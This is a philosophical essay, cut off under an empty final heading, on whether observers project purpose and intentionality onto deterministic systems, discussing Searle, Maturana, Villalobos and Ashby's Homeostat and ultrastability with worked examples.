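# Whether observers project purpose and intentionality onto deterministic systems, and what follows for machines

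## The claim and the terms it needs

People routinely explain the behavior of living things by its purpose. They say that a root grows downward to reach water, or that a bird sings to attract a mate. Some philosophers and cyberneticists (cybernetics is the study of control and feedback in animals and machines) hold that this purpose belongs to the observer's description and not to the organism, which they consider a deterministic physical system like any other. Several of them extend the view to intentionality, the mind's directedness at the world, which they attribute only to creatures with language. The dispute also concerns machines, because people describe many of them as wanting, seeking and knowing things.

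A bacterium in water with more sugar on one side swims in straight runs, and between runs it tumbles and comes out pointing in a random direction. Receptors on its surface bind sugar, and a chain of reactions links them to the motors that drive the cell. The cell tumbles less often while the sugar around it is getting denser, so runs towards the sugar last longer than runs away from it, and the cell drifts to where the sugar is. A biologist will say that it swims that way in order to feed. Does "in order to feed" describe the bacterium or the biologist's way of looking at it? The chemistry brings the cell to the sugar whether or not anyone uses the phrase, but somebody who knows the phrase and none of the chemistry can still guess where the cells will be in ten minutes.

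In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, the philosopher John Searle discusses a similar case, a green plant that turns its leaves towards the sun. The causal explanation is that the plant secretes a growth hormone, auxin, whose uneven concentration bends the leaves towards the light. The functional explanation is that turning helps photosynthesis and so helps the plant survive. Searle accepts both explanations but denies that the plant turns in order to survive. In his view, plants tend to survive because they are disposed to turn anyway. The same presumably goes for bacteria and sugar. Philosophers of biology disagree about whether this eliminates the purpose or only explains where it came from.

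### Intentionality, content, teleology, determinism

"Intentionality" is the property of being about or directed at something. A belief that it is raining is about the weather, and a fear of dogs is directed at dogs. Searle (1995), in *The Construction of Social Reality*, points out that intending to go to the movies is just one intentional state among others. So whether the bacterium acts on purpose is a different question from whether anything in it is about sugar, although people who answer one often think they have answered both.

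Content, a narrower term, is what a thought or sentence represents about the world, and it can be true or false. A bacterium will swim toward higher concentrations of some compounds it cannot digest, because they bind to its sugar receptors. If the cell has content, it has mistaken the compound for food. If it has none, a molecule has bound to a receptor and triggered the usual reactions, and this is a mistake only by the standard of somebody who knows what the receptor is "for".

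Teleology is being for an end, or explaining something by the end it serves. The philosopher Christian Wolff coined the word in 1728, as *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990) recounts. Ordinary goal-directed behaviour does not require a future event to cause earlier ones. Someone hunting for lost car keys draws on past experience, and finding the keys later does not cause the search. Scientists have distrusted teleology because they took it to imply such backward causation, a belief that the philosopher Ernest Nagel classed as superstition. The same essay cites Gerd Sommerhoff's observation that a rat that has learned to run a maze will swim to the food box if the experimenter floods the maze. Swimming and running use different muscle movements, so a list of learned movements leaves out something about the rat's past and present that a list of goals captures.

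Determinism is the thesis that a system's present state, together with whatever acts on it, fixes what it does next. A deterministic system's behaviour might still be teleological, meaning that it is for something, and anyone who thinks determinism rules this out needs to give an argument.

### What depends on an observer

Most of the dispute's vocabulary comes from Searle's distinction between intrinsic and observer-relative features. A banknote's mass and chemical composition are intrinsic, since the paper would have them whatever anybody thought. Its status as money is observer-relative because it depends on people treating the note as money. Searle's rough test is to ask whether the feature could exist if there had never been any sentient beings.

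Searle adds that an observer-relative feature need not be a matter of opinion. An object is a screwdriver only relative to its makers and users, yet anyone can check that it is one, and a person who calls it a spoon is wrong. He also points out that while being a screwdriver is relative to the people who regard the object as one, their regarding it that way is an intrinsic feature of them. He therefore counts mental states among the intrinsic features of the world, as an explicit exception to his rough test.

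Searle treats biological functions as observer-relative. The heart pumps blood and the organism's survival depends on the pumping, and both facts are intrinsic to nature. In his view, calling pumping the heart's *function* adds no further natural fact. It adds our own value that survival is good, which lets us speak of malfunction and of better and worse hearts. If we valued glorifying God with thumping noises above all else, the heart's function would be to thump, and a noisier heart would be a better one. The example is good evidence that calling a heart "better" requires a standard, but weaker evidence that the standard must come from us. One might think the organism supplies its own standard, since it dies when its heart stops, and a good deal of the philosophy of biology consists of attempts to make that idea precise.

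For intentionality Searle separates three kinds of statement:

- "I am thirsty", said truly, reports a real state of the speaker, one that involves a desire to drink. Searle calls this intrinsic intentionality; the more usual name is original intentionality.
- "The French sentence *j'ai grand soif* means 'I am very thirsty'" is also literally true, but the string of words might have meant something else or nothing. It borrows its meaning from people who speak French, so its intentionality is derived.
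- "My lawn is thirsty" is a figure of speech. The lawn is in a condition in which the speaker would be thirsty. Searle calls this "as-if" intentionality, and insists that it is not a kind of intentionality at all.

Thermostats that "perceive" the temperature are as-if cases, like the lawn. So is the gut, which an article in a pharmacology journal credited with decision making. Searle argues that if we deny the difference between real and as-if cases, everything in the universe has a mind. A falling stone behaves as if it wanted to reach the centre of the earth and followed a rule for getting there, and everything else that obeys laws of nature also behaves as if it were following some rule.

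That reply works against somebody who would credit a stone with purposes, but not against somebody who would deny that a bacterium has purposes of its own. A person who thinks that observers project purposes onto organisms accepts the distinction and classes organisms with the lawn. But the distinction does not support that classification. Searle calls human thirst, hunger and sight intrinsic, facts of our biology that do not depend on how anyone describes us, and he says the same of his dog. His account of observer-relative features also needs observers whose own attitudes are not observer-relative. To conclude that living beings in general have only projected purposes, one therefore needs a further premise about organisms.

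Searle goes further on machines than his remarks on thermostats suggest. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), he argues that even computation is observer-relative, because a physical state counts as a 0 or a 1 only if somebody assigns it that role. On the textbook definition, he says, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, since some pattern of molecular movements in it had the same formal structure as the program. He grants that a stricter definition, which requires the right causal relations among the states, could probably rule out the wall, but he denies that it would make computation intrinsic to the physics. So for Searle, people have original intentionality, while a computer is a computer only because its users treat it as one. The projection view, by contrast, gives an organism such as the bacterium the same status as a machine such as the thermostat.

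### From Kant to the cybernetics of the observer

The idea that purpose in nature has to do with how we judge goes back at least to Immanuel Kant's *Critique of Judgment* of 1790. Kant's model of a purpose is the artefact, which exists partly because an artisan had a concept of it. But he also calls a thing purposive, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology* explains, if we can conceive how it is possible only by assuming that it was designed, whether or not it was. Organisms are his chief example. The whole seems to determine the parts, while mechanical causation as we understand it runs only from parts to whole, so we fall back on an analogy with intelligent design. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant insists that we may use this analogy only regulatively, to guide research, and not constitutively, to claim that organisms really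 are products of design. His view resembles the projection view, except that he thought human beings *must* judge organisms in this way, while modern projectionists think that biology can explain how organisms work without it.

The cybernetic account of purpose grew out of work on anti-aircraft fire. During the Second World War the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The device was not a success, but according to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the work led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as negative feedback, in which a system acts to reduce the difference between its current state and a target state. With the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the two men developed this idea into a classification of behaviour in both animals and machines. *Behavior, Purpose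 and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) calls active behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", and reserves "teleological" for purposeful behaviour that is continually corrected by the remaining error. A target-seeking torpedo is purposeful, but a clock is not, however orderly its movement, because it moves towards no final condition. A snake's strike is purposeful but too fast to be corrected on the way. An amoeba following a source uses feedback without prediction, while a cat that runs to where the mouse is going to be uses both. The scheme also suggested a hypothesis about the brain. A machine with badly damped feedback overshoots its target in wider and wider swings, and patients with damage to the cerebellum do much the same when they lift a glass of water to their lips. Rosenblueth and colleagues inferred that the cerebellum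 controls the feedback in purposeful movement. Their definition makes teleology compatible with determinism and contrasts it only with behaviour that lacks such feedback.

Their definition doesn't settle what part the observer plays. They write "may be interpreted" and concede that the phrase is vague, yet they also call the torpedo intrinsically purposeful and the purpose of a voluntary act a physiological fact. Inside the torpedo, one signal corrects another whether or not anybody is watching. An observer seems to add the word "goal" for the state at which the error reaches zero, which leaves open whether the word reports a discovery about the torpedo or is a convenient label. The philosopher Richard Taylor replied in 1950 that talk of purpose was superfluous here, since ordinary causes explained everything in the examples. Later cyberneticists turned their attention to the observer. Heinz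 von Foerster distinguished first-order cybernetics, the study of observed systems, from second-order cybernetics, the study of observing systems. The second kind includes the scientist who describes a frog or a torpedo, and the mistakes such descriptions can lead to.

### Four theses that sound alike

"Purpose is in the eye of the observer" can mean several things. Applied to the sentence "the bacterium swims towards the sugar in order to feed", the candidates come apart:

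- Purposes are unreal. The sentence is false, or at best a figure of speech like the thirsty lawn, and a finished biology would do without it.
- Purposes are real but relative to a description. The sentence is true in the way that "this is a screwdriver" is true: given that we count feeding and survival as goods, feeding is what the swimming is for.
- Purposes are useful fictions. Taken literally the sentence is false, but people who reason as if it were true predict well, and so they have good reason to keep it.
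- Purposes are real but content is not yet present. The cell does pursue sugar, whoever is or isn't looking, though nothing in it says anything about sugar that could be true or false.

Searle holds that biological functions are relative to observers. Readers of the philosopher Daniel Dennett disagree about how to classify his intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The idea that purposes come before content is close to what Daniel Hutto and Glenda Satne call Ur-intentionality, an organism's directedness at things in its surroundings without any content.

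Evidence for one thesis may not bear on another. If Searle is right that our values enter whenever we speak of a heart's function, then functions are relative to observers, but that doesn't make them unreal. Money is relative to observers too, and courts still convict people of forging it. Similarly, a biochemist might explain every turn the bacterium takes without mentioning feeding. That would support both the view that purposes are unreal and the view that they are useful fictions, so it couldn't decide between them. Nor would it count against the view that purposes are relative to observers, since anyone who holds that view would already expect such an explanation.

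### The two claims

Mario Villalobos gives the fullest recent statement of the projection view in *The Biological Roots of Cognition and the Social Origins of Mind* (2014), building on the cyberneticist Ross Ashby and the neurophysiologist Humberto Maturana. He makes two claims.

The first is that living beings are strictly deterministic systems, and that observers project teleology, or purpose, onto their behaviour, along with agency, control and information. Villalobos says these have no "operational reality", meaning that they play no part in how the organism works. This is closest to the thesis that purposes are unreal, although he also speaks of "explanatory fictions" when he rejects representations inside the nervous system.

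The second claim is that intentionality and representational content, which Villalobos treats as the marks of the mental, appear only when communication through social coupling has developed into language. Social coupling is the process in which organisms that live together keep adjusting their behaviour to one another. Villalobos presents this claim as exploratory. It needs more defence than the first because it implies that the dog whose thirst Searle regards as an intrinsic fact has no mental content, and that its thirst isn't even directed at anything.

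Neither claim entails the other. One can hold, roughly as Searle does, that observers project purposes onto bacteria and plants, but that a dog, though it has no language, really wants water and sees where it is. One can also hold that a bacterium really does seek sugar, but that nothing was true or false before there were speakers. Anyone who accepts both claims must explain how organisms without purposes or content gave rise to observers who ascribe them.

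## The argument from determinism

Villalobos bases his first claim, that observers project purposes onto organisms, on an account of how physical systems change. He takes much of it from Maturana. On this account, an organism's physical state and what acts on it determine everything it does, just as with a river, so purposes play no causal role.

### Triggers and instructions

In *Biology of Language*, Maturana (1978) distinguishes a system's organisation from its structure. The organisation is the set of relations between parts that makes the system a thing of a certain class, such as a chair. The structure is the actual parts and relations between them. Replacing a metal chair's legs with wooden ones, to use Villalobos's example, changes its structure but not its organisation, so it is still a chair. Taking it apart and making a table out of the pieces destroys the organisation, so it is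 no longer a chair. An organism's structure changes all the time, but the organism stays alive as long as it keeps its organisation.

In a structure-determined system, the system's own structure specifies every change. Outside events can trigger a change, but they don't determine what it will be. Villalobos illustrates this with a laptop. A finger presses the power button and the laptop turns on. A few minutes later the same finger presses the button just as hard, and the laptop turns off. Since the press was the same, the difference must come from the state the laptop was in. When the laptop stops responding after six years, the fault is in the laptop, not the finger. Structure also determines what can affect a system at all, which is why a light touch changes what a phone is doing but does nothing to a piece of marble.

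The opposite of a trigger would be an instruction, an outside influence that fixes the result by itself. Maturana (1978), in *Cognition*, gives the example of King Midas, whose touch turned anything to gold. He thinks that science could not study systems that took instructions. Scientists tell systems apart by how differently they respond to the same treatment, but any two of these systems would respond by ending up in the same state. A chemist with Midas's touch could not learn what samples were made of, because they would all turn to gold.

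This does rule out Midas, but calling the surroundings "only a trigger" shouldn't suggest that they contribute little. Pressing A on a laptop produces a different letter from pressing B, even if the laptop was in the same state before each press. We can write the next state as *f*(*s*, *x*), where *s* is the present state and *x* is whatever acts on the system. The structure supplies *f* and *s*, and the surroundings supply *x*. Maturana more or less agrees, since he says the surroundings select which of a system's possible histories takes place.

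The argument also doesn't establish determinism, because a system can be free of instruction and still be random. On the textbook reading of quantum mechanics, two identical radioactive atoms can decay at different times with nothing to account for the difference. Nothing instructs the atoms, and physicists can still study them by measuring half-lives. On this reading, Maturana is wrong to conclude that chance enters science only as a computational device for systems that nobody can observe in detail.

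### Rivers and stars

Villalobos's general position is strict naturalism, the view that biologists should explain organisms with the same assumptions and principles that scientists use for every other natural system. In Villalobos's examples, a river does not try to reach the sea, and the Sun gives off light through nuclear fusion but doesn't use fusion as a means of making light. The Moon makes no mistake when it blocks the Sun during an eclipse, and lightning does not choose its path to the ground from a set of options. If all but one of a group of comets crashed into Jupiter, nobody would say the remaining comet understood gravity better. Scientists explain all of this without purposes. Villalobos argues that organisms are not different in kind, so scientists should explain them without purposes too.

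The parity argument depends on what "different in kind" means. Villalobos grants that organisms have distinctive features and suggests that one of them, autopoiesis, may be theirs alone. An autopoietic system continually produces its own components and boundary. Digestion and heredity also occur only in organisms, but they are ordinary physical processes, and nobody concludes from their absence in rivers that biologists should stop talking about them. So the parity argument excludes purposes only if having a purpose would make an organism more than an ordinary physical system, as having a soul would. Someone who thinks that having a purpose is a matter of being built in a certain way can accept that organisms and rivers are metaphysically on a par and still say that organisms have purposes.

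Villalobos openly starts from this parity and then tries to vindicate it. He would keep it even if he could not use it to explain behaviour well. To justify this, he imagines a medieval dispute about a child with epilepsy. The priest has a detailed theory of demons, while a citizen who suspects a bodily disorder has hardly any theory. Most of us would side with the citizen, and Villalobos infers that a sound metaphysics can matter more than a full explanation. That general point seems right. But we side with the citizen because we already think that demons don't exist, and whether purposes exist is the point in dispute.

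### Ashby's machines

Villalobos's more specific argument depends on determinism and draws on Ashby's cybernetics. He describes organisms as "deterministic machines of closed transitions". A machine, in Ashby's sense, is any system whose next state arises from its present state. Past states no longer exist and future states don't exist yet, so neither can turn into anything. A dying cat suffers because of its present injury, not because it will be dead in a minute. "Closed transitions" refers to conservation. A new physical thing always forms out of something that already existed, and when it breaks up, its matter and energy go into something else.

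The word "deterministic" covers three principles:

- The Principle of Configurational Determinism (PCD) says that every physical variable has exactly one value at a time. If a thermometer can only tell us that a liquid is between 33 and 36 degrees, the uncertainty is ours. The liquid doesn't have several temperatures at once.
- The Principle of Evolutionary Determinism (PED) says that the same conditions, in the system and around it, always lead to the same sequence of states. Rewind the videotape, and the same film plays again.
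- The Principle of Structural Determinism (PSD) is Maturana's principle about the laptop. The system's own structure specifies its changes, and outside events only trigger them.

PED is what most people mean by determinism. PCD is compatible with any amount of chance, since a coin that lands at random still lands on one side.

Ashby's account of memory illustrates Villalobos's argument. It describes a box with an input and two connected parts, A and B. Part A does something noticeable when the input is at *p* and B is at *q*, and B gets to *q* only after the input has been at *s*. One observer sees the whole box and predicts A's behaviour from the present states of the input and B. Another observer can't see B. He finds that *p* sometimes produces the behaviour and sometimes doesn't, until he notices that it always does when *s* came just before. He can then predict A as well as the first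 observer, and he says that the box remembers *s*. In Ashby's view, the second observer appeals to "memory" to make up for not seeing B. The past state *s* no longer exists, so only the present state of the box acts on A.

If an observer can project memory in this way to make up for a hidden mechanism, perhaps observers project goals for the same reason, with the future in place of the past. But part B of the box does fit the word "memory", because the earlier input put it in its current state. Ashby has shown that the past doesn't act directly on the present, but not that B isn't a memory in the sense in which a computer has one. Villalobos anticipates a version of this reply, on which an animal carries an internal representation of the past event. He compares it to borrowing more money to pay off a debt, because one now has to explain how a set of neurons can be *about* anything. That is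 a fair worry about content, but less of one about goals, unless one assumes that a system can have a goal only by representing it.

Villalobos says that he doesn't need the physical world to be deterministic, only that determinism is the safer assumption for studying it. Physicists disagree about what quantum mechanics implies, and some interpretations are deterministic. He also quotes the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who says that when a condition produces an effect only some of the time, biologists look for a hidden factor, and that they have discovered most enzymes, vitamins and viruses this way. This is a good reason to keep looking for causes. But if determinism is only a working assumption, it supports advice about how to do biology, not Villalobos's claim that purposes have no "operational reality".

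### The drifting boat

Villalobos calls the behaviour of such systems "structural drift". A helmsman steers a boat along a route he chose to reach his destination, while a drifting boat goes wherever its construction and the physical forces on it take it. On this view, every organism is like the drifting boat, with no goal and no control over its course.

Organisms don't look adrift, because they find food and avoid predators. Villalobos explains this with a story adapted from Maturana's *Biology of Cognition* (1970). A man has lived his whole life below the decks of a ship and knows nothing of the world outside. Under hypnosis, he has learned to work buttons and levers so that the numbers on a screen keep a certain pattern. He doesn't know that the numbers come from sensors on the hull or that his levers move the ship. The ship avoids reefs and storms, and anyone watching from outside would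 say it had a good helmsman, but Villalobos says it is drifting. Maturana has a similar example in which a pilot lands in zero visibility. When his wife and friends praise the landing, the pilot asks what landing they mean, since all he did was keep some dials within limits.

The story shows that a ship can avoid reefs although nobody aboard is trying to avoid them. It still involves purpose, because the man is trying to keep the numbers in their pattern, and whoever fitted the sensors and hypnotised him presumably wanted the ship to stay afloat. Replacing the man with wiring and the shipbuilder with natural selection would bring the story closer to what Villalobos believes about organisms. But "drift" would then describe both a ship that steers clear of every reef it meets and one that runs onto the first, since neither has a helmsman. Somebody who says that the ship that avoids reefs has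 a goal is pointing to a physical difference between the two, and the argument has to show that this difference doesn't amount to a goal.

### The argument step by step

Villalobos doesn't number his premises, but his reasoning comes to something like this:

1. An organism's present structure fixes every change in it, given what acts on it from outside.
2. So at any moment there is only one thing that the organism can do.
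3. A system that can do only one thing has no control over what it does.
4. A goal could make a difference to behaviour only in a system that had alternatives and control.
5. So goals do no causal work in organisms.

Premise 1 can stand as a working assumption, and premise 2 follows from it if "can do" means "can do in exactly these conditions". In another sense, the organism can do many other things. A bacterium swimming straight would be more likely to tumble if the sugar around it thinned out. Villalobos says such alternatives exist only in the minds of observers, who can imagine how things might have gone. Yet Maturana's own theory relies on them, since in that theory a system's structure determines which changes the system could survive and which would destroy it. Being breakable is a fact about a phone, even if the phone stays in a drawer and nobody ever takes a hammer to it.

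Premise 3 has the same ambiguity. If control means being able to act differently in exactly the same conditions, no deterministic system has it. But in the engineer's sense, an autopilot that turns the rudder whenever the wind pushes a boat off course controls the boat, even though it is as deterministic as a floating log. Villalobos regards this use of "control" as a harmless metaphor from human relations. However, the autopilot literally corrects the boat's course, which a log can't do, and this difference seems to be what matters for goals. Rosenblueth and colleagues defined teleology by this kind of correction, and their definition doesn't require the ability to act differently in identical conditions.

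That makes premise 4 the weakest. Villalobos nearly states it when he says that anyone who wants organisms to act for goals must think of them as non-deterministic. He also challenges his opponents to show how a deterministic system could have goals. The obvious answer is that the goal might be part of the system's present structure, like the setting on a boat's autopilot. Changing the setting changes where the boat goes. The structure then determines everything the boat does, and the goal helps cause that behavior because it is part of the structure.

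### The levels reply

A more general objection is that a system can be deterministic at one level of description while goals explain its behavior at a higher one. Suppose a system has four detailed states, and state 1 always leads to state 3, while state 2 always leads to state 4. A biologist calls states 1 and 2 "hungry", state 3 "eating" and state 4 "searching". In her terms, a hungry system may either eat or search next, although each detailed state has only one successor. The philosopher Christian List has defended free will along these lines, arguing that an agent can have real alternatives even if physics is deterministic.

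The reply to the argument from determinism also appeals to causal explanation. Sommerhoff's rat reaches the food box whether it has to run or swim, and it might have gone elsewhere if it had had a different goal. So the goal seems to explain where the rat ends up, much as the temperature of a gas explains its pressure better than a list of its molecules would.

A strict naturalist can use Ashby's box to answer the point about alternatives. The biologist finds the hungry system's future open only because she has lumped states 1 and 2 together, and an observer who told them apart would see one possible future. This is a good answer if the question is whether the system could have done otherwise in exactly the same state. It doesn't address the point about causes, which doesn't depend on the future being open.

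Maturana says that the whole takes no part in the processes its components generate. The components act on their neighbours, and an observer sees regulation in the result. But this would rule out too much. Villalobos explains that the button turned the laptop off because the laptop was on, and being on is a state of the whole machine that many arrangements of electrons could realise. He also accepts that a cube is solid although "solid" doesn't apply to its molecules, so he can't object to higher-level properties as such.

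His better answer is that some apparent properties are not higher-level properties. The Sun seems to go round the Earth, and astronomy explains why it seems so, but nobody calls the Sun's orbit an emergent property of the solar system. He puts goals in the same class. The comparison is imperfect, because the Sun's apparent motion depends on where the observer stands, while the rat reaches the food whoever is watching. But a stone released anywhere on the sides of a valley also ends up at the bottom whoever is watching, and few people would say it had a goal. The levels reply shows that determinism doesn't rule out goals, but it doesn't identify what the rat has that the stone lacks.

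### Would random steps make a difference?

Two imaginary bacteria both tumble less often as the sugar around them gets denser. In one, each tumble is a matter of chance, and the sugar only changes the odds. In the other, a hidden mechanism fixes every tumble in advance, with the same overall frequencies. Both end up where the sugar is, and it is hard to believe that only the first swims there for a purpose. A language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly choosing a next word, can draw each word at random according to its calculated probabilities or always take the most probable one. It is just as hard to believe that switching between these settings gives the program purposes or takes them away.

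Villalobos could agree, since he says that indeterminism is necessary for goals, not that it is sufficient. But if the random bacterium also lacks purposes, something other than determinism must explain their absence. We can rewrite premise 1 to say that present structure and surroundings fix the *probability* of every change. Goals still add nothing beyond the physics, and the argument no longer needs the steps about alternatives and control. This version is safer because no discovery about quantum mechanics could undermine it.

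Even if a system's structure and surroundings fully account for its behavior, goals play no part in that behavior only if they are something beyond the structure. Those who think a goal is part of how a system is built, as an autopilot's setting is, will accept the premise and reject the conclusion. To answer them, a strict naturalist has to examine the structures that make organisms and autopilots behave as they do and explain why none of them counts as a goal.

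## How stable systems come to look goal-directed

In *The Apparent (Ur-)Intentionality of Living Beings and the Game of Content*, Abramova and Villalobos (2015) use Ashby's theory of stability to explain why living things look goal-directed. They describe a series of systems, from a cube on a table to a living animal. Each system looks more goal-directed than the one before, and they argue that this is only because its stability is more complex. If they are right, the animal has no more of a goal than the cube does.

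### From a cube to a greenhouse

Abramova and Villalobos call a system stable if it returns by itself to its earlier condition after a disturbance. A cube is stable in this sense, because it drops back flat if you tilt it slightly and let go. A cone standing on its point is unstable, because any push topples it. A pendulum is stable like the cube, but it looks more purposeful. If you push it left it swings back right, and if you push it right it swings back left, but it always ends up hanging straight down. Ashby remarks in *Design for a Brain* (1952) that a medieval scientist would have said that the pendulum "seeks the centre". Abramova and Villalobos think we get this impression because the response varies with the push while the end state stays the same, as if the pendulum had a fixed goal and adjusted its behaviour to reach it. But gravity explains every swing, and no physicist today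 thinks a pendulum has a goal.

The next systems in the series have feedback. A cube falls back under its own weight, whereas a steam engine with a Watt governor has a mechanism that corrects its speed. The engine spins a pair of weights, which move apart as they speed up and close the throttle, so less steam reaches the engine and it slows down. If the engine runs too slowly, the weights drop together and open the throttle. A thermostat does the same for temperature. In both, the causes form a loop, which has to counteract changes in speed or temperature. If a mechanic fits one part of the governor in reverse, a little extra speed opens the throttle further and the engine keeps accelerating. Stability is therefore a property of the whole loop, not of any part of it. Ashby points out that joining two unstable systems can even produce a stable one.

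A thermostat keeps one variable steady. A greenhouse may do this for three or four, such as temperature, humidity, ventilation and light, and an animal's body does it for many. How the variables affect one another matters more than how many there are. In the greenhouse that Abramova and Villalobos describe, the heating can run without disturbing the humidity or the light. In a body, a change in the heart and blood vessels eventually affects the kidneys, and the kidneys affect the balance of salts. The animal's behaviour results from many such loops running at once and at different speeds, so its causes are much harder to see than those of a pendulum's motion.

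Some of these loops run through the outside world. When blood sugar falls too low, the adrenal glands secrete adrenaline, which makes the liver release stored sugar. The fall also stimulates the appetite, and the animal eats. Ashby sees no break between the two responses. He says a fish that needs water only has to swallow, while an antelope has to search for a river, travel to it and find a way down the bank. On this view, the antelope's journey keeps a variable within limits, just as sweating does.

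### The Homeostat

All the loops so far have fixed connections, but animals also learn. Ashby's standard example is a kitten that meets a fire for the first time. It may paw at the fire, stalk it or walk into it. The grown cat sits at a comfortable distance, moves closer when the fire burns low and jumps away when a coal falls out. Something in the kitten has changed for the better. Ashby refused to say that it changed *because* this would be better for the cat later, since he wanted to explain how such improvements come about. *A framework for adaptive behaviour* (Di Paolo, 2006) describes this method as treating the organism first as a purposeless machine, so that one has to explain its purposeful behaviour rather than assume it.

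Ashby's solution was a second feedback loop that acts on the first. The first loop runs from the animal's senses through its nervous system to its muscles, and back to the senses through the surroundings. The second loop responds to what Ashby calls essential variables, such as body temperature, which have to stay within certain limits for the animal to live. While they do, the second loop does nothing. When one of them goes outside its limits, the second loop keeps changing the settings of the first until the variable comes back. Ashby calls such a system ultrastable and compares it with an ordinary automatic pilot. An ordinary autopilot connected to the ailerons the wrong way round will make every roll worse until the plane crashes. An ultrastable autopilot would also make the roll worse at first, but once the roll passed a limit, its connections would keep changing until the plane flew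 level.

Ashby built a machine, the Homeostat, to test his reasoning. It had four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top, and was meant to keep each magnet's angle from its central position within limits. A wire on each magnet dipped into a trough of water with an electrode at each end, and picked up a voltage that depended on the magnet's angle. The unit turned this voltage into a current roughly proportional to the angle and sent it to the other three units, where it passed through coils that pushed on their magnets. When any one magnet moved, it therefore changed the forces on all the others, and their movements changed the forces on the first.

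The strength and direction of these connections determined whether the magnets settled at the centre or swung away from it. The operator could set them by hand or leave them to a stepping switch in each unit. Each switch had 25 positions, with values that Ashby took from a table of random numbers, so the four switches allowed 390,625 combinations. When a magnet swung about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closed and the switch in its unit moved to the next position, then kept moving at intervals for as long as the magnet stayed there.

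In the simplest test, Ashby used one unit and fed its output back into it. When he pushed the magnet aside, it returned to the centre. He then reversed the connection, so the current drove the magnet outwards. The magnet swung past the limit, the switch moved one place, and the new value happened to bring the magnet back. When he reversed the connection a second time, the switch went through three values that didn't work before it reached one that did.

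In a later test, Ashby joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre so that they could only move together, a complication nobody had thought of when he built the machine. This made the system unstable, and the switches moved until they reached settings at which it was stable again. When he removed the fibre, the system became unstable once more, because the new settings worked only with the fibre in place.

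The encyclopedia entry on Principia Cybernetica Web's *Homeostat* page says only that one may interpret the machine's essential values as a goal. This wording is more cautious than the natural description, that the machine was looking for a way to keep its magnets in the middle. Rosenblueth and colleagues had hedged in much the same words when they defined purposeful behaviour.

### An ultrastable system by hand

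One can follow the principle with a pencil. Take a system with a single variable *x*, which has to stay within 3 of zero. At every step the system multiplies *x* by a setting *a*:

*x*(*t*+1) = *a* · *x*(*t*)

This is the first loop, since each value of *x* produces the next. The second loop changes *a*. Whenever *x* is outside the limits, *a* takes the next value in the list 1.5, −1.2, 0.5, and after the last value it returns to the first. Suppose *x* starts at 1 and *a* at 1.5.

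| Step | *x* | Within 3 of zero? | Setting for the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | yes | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1.5 | yes | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | yes | 1.5 |
| 3 | 3.375 | no | −1.2 |
| 4 | −4.05 | no | 0.5 |
| 5 | −2.025 | yes | 0.5 |
| 6 | −1.01 | yes | 0.5 |

From then on *x* halves at every step and settles towards zero. A setting between −1 and 1 makes *x* shrink and a setting outside that range makes it grow, so 0.5 is the only number on the list that could have worked. An onlooker who could see *x* but not the rule would watch it drift away from zero, jump to the other side and then return. He would probably say that the system had searched for a way back and found one. But the system changes *a* only when *x* is too far out, and it doesn't compare the settings or calculate where they lead.

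The onlooker could find this out by changing *x*. Suppose *x* has settled near zero, with *a* at 0.5. If he moves *x* to 2, it goes to 1 and then to 0.5, and *a* never changes. If he moves it to 10, a system with a little foresight would keep *a* at 0.5, which would bring *x* back inside the limits in two steps, first to 5 and then to 2.5. This system drops 0.5, the only setting that works, because 10 is outside the limits. *x* then goes to 15, to −18 and to −9, and the system drops 0.5 again and starts another pass through the list. Each pass leaves *x* only a tenth closer to zero than the last, so it takes twelve passes, or 36 steps, before *x* is back within the limits and *a* stays at 0.5.

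Ashby found a similar pattern in *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal that lives attached to a surface in a tube. When the zoologist Herbert Jennings directed a cloud of carmine grains at one, it carried on as usual at first. Then it bent to one side, and when the grains kept coming it briefly reversed the beating of its cilia, which drove the water away. Next it contracted into its tube, and after many contractions it broke loose and swam off to make a new tube elsewhere. Jennings concluded that an injurious condition keeps an organism's behaviour changing until some change brings relief. The Homeostat behaved the same way. The resemblance is good evidence that a mechanism without foresight could produce such behaviour, but weaker evidence that *Stentor* works this way, because Ashby inferred its changing internal settings from its behaviour.

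### Switching off and falling apart

Abramova and Villalobos imagine a "Super Homeostat", a larger machine with many interconnected ultrastable systems. Ashby called such an arrangement a multistable system, and they think organisms are multistable too. But they say the machine would still lack one thing that organisms have.

A thermostat that loses power stops working, but its parts hold together, and it works again when the power returns. An animal holds together only as long as matter and energy keep flowing through it. If the flow stops for long enough, the animal dies and disintegrates, and restoring food and oxygen can't revive it. In physics terms, the thermostat exists at or near thermodynamic equilibrium, the state in which no flows of matter or energy remain to drive change. The animal is a dissipative structure, which keeps its form only far from equilibrium.

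Candle flames and whirlpools are also dissipative structures. A flame recovers its shape after flickering in a light draught, but goes out without air. Flames lack second-order feedback, which the Homeostat has. Abramova and Villalobos believe that only living beings are dissipative structures with second-order feedback. They may be right about animals with brains, but Villalobos admits that it is unclear how second-order feedback would be arranged in single-celled organisms, and he only assumes that they could have some form of it.

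The combination makes organisms look as if they were struggling to survive. Villalobos compares it to a volume of water that hangs halfway down a slope and flows back up when something pushes it lower. When an animal has not drunk for some time and the water in its body falls below the normal range, the second loop starts the animal moving and keeps altering its movements until one of them brings in water. We see an animal that gets up, walks to the kitchen and drinks in order to quench its thirst. Some philosophers think that an organism's dependence on its own activity gives it purposes of its own, but Abramova and Villalobos think that this dependence only makes the appearance of purpose more convincing.

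Complexity may not be what makes the appearance of purpose convincing. Someone who watches a cat walk to its bowl knows nothing about its thermodynamics. And the Homeostat, which is near the top of the series, doesn't look very purposeful. Villalobos says that an observer sees only four boxes that never move, with needles and buttons on them. Battle (2015), in *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom*, put the same kind of control system into a mobile robot whose task is to stay within range of a light. I expect the robot to look much more purposeful than Ashby's boxes, although its control system is no more complex in principle.

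### From explained appearance to mere appearance

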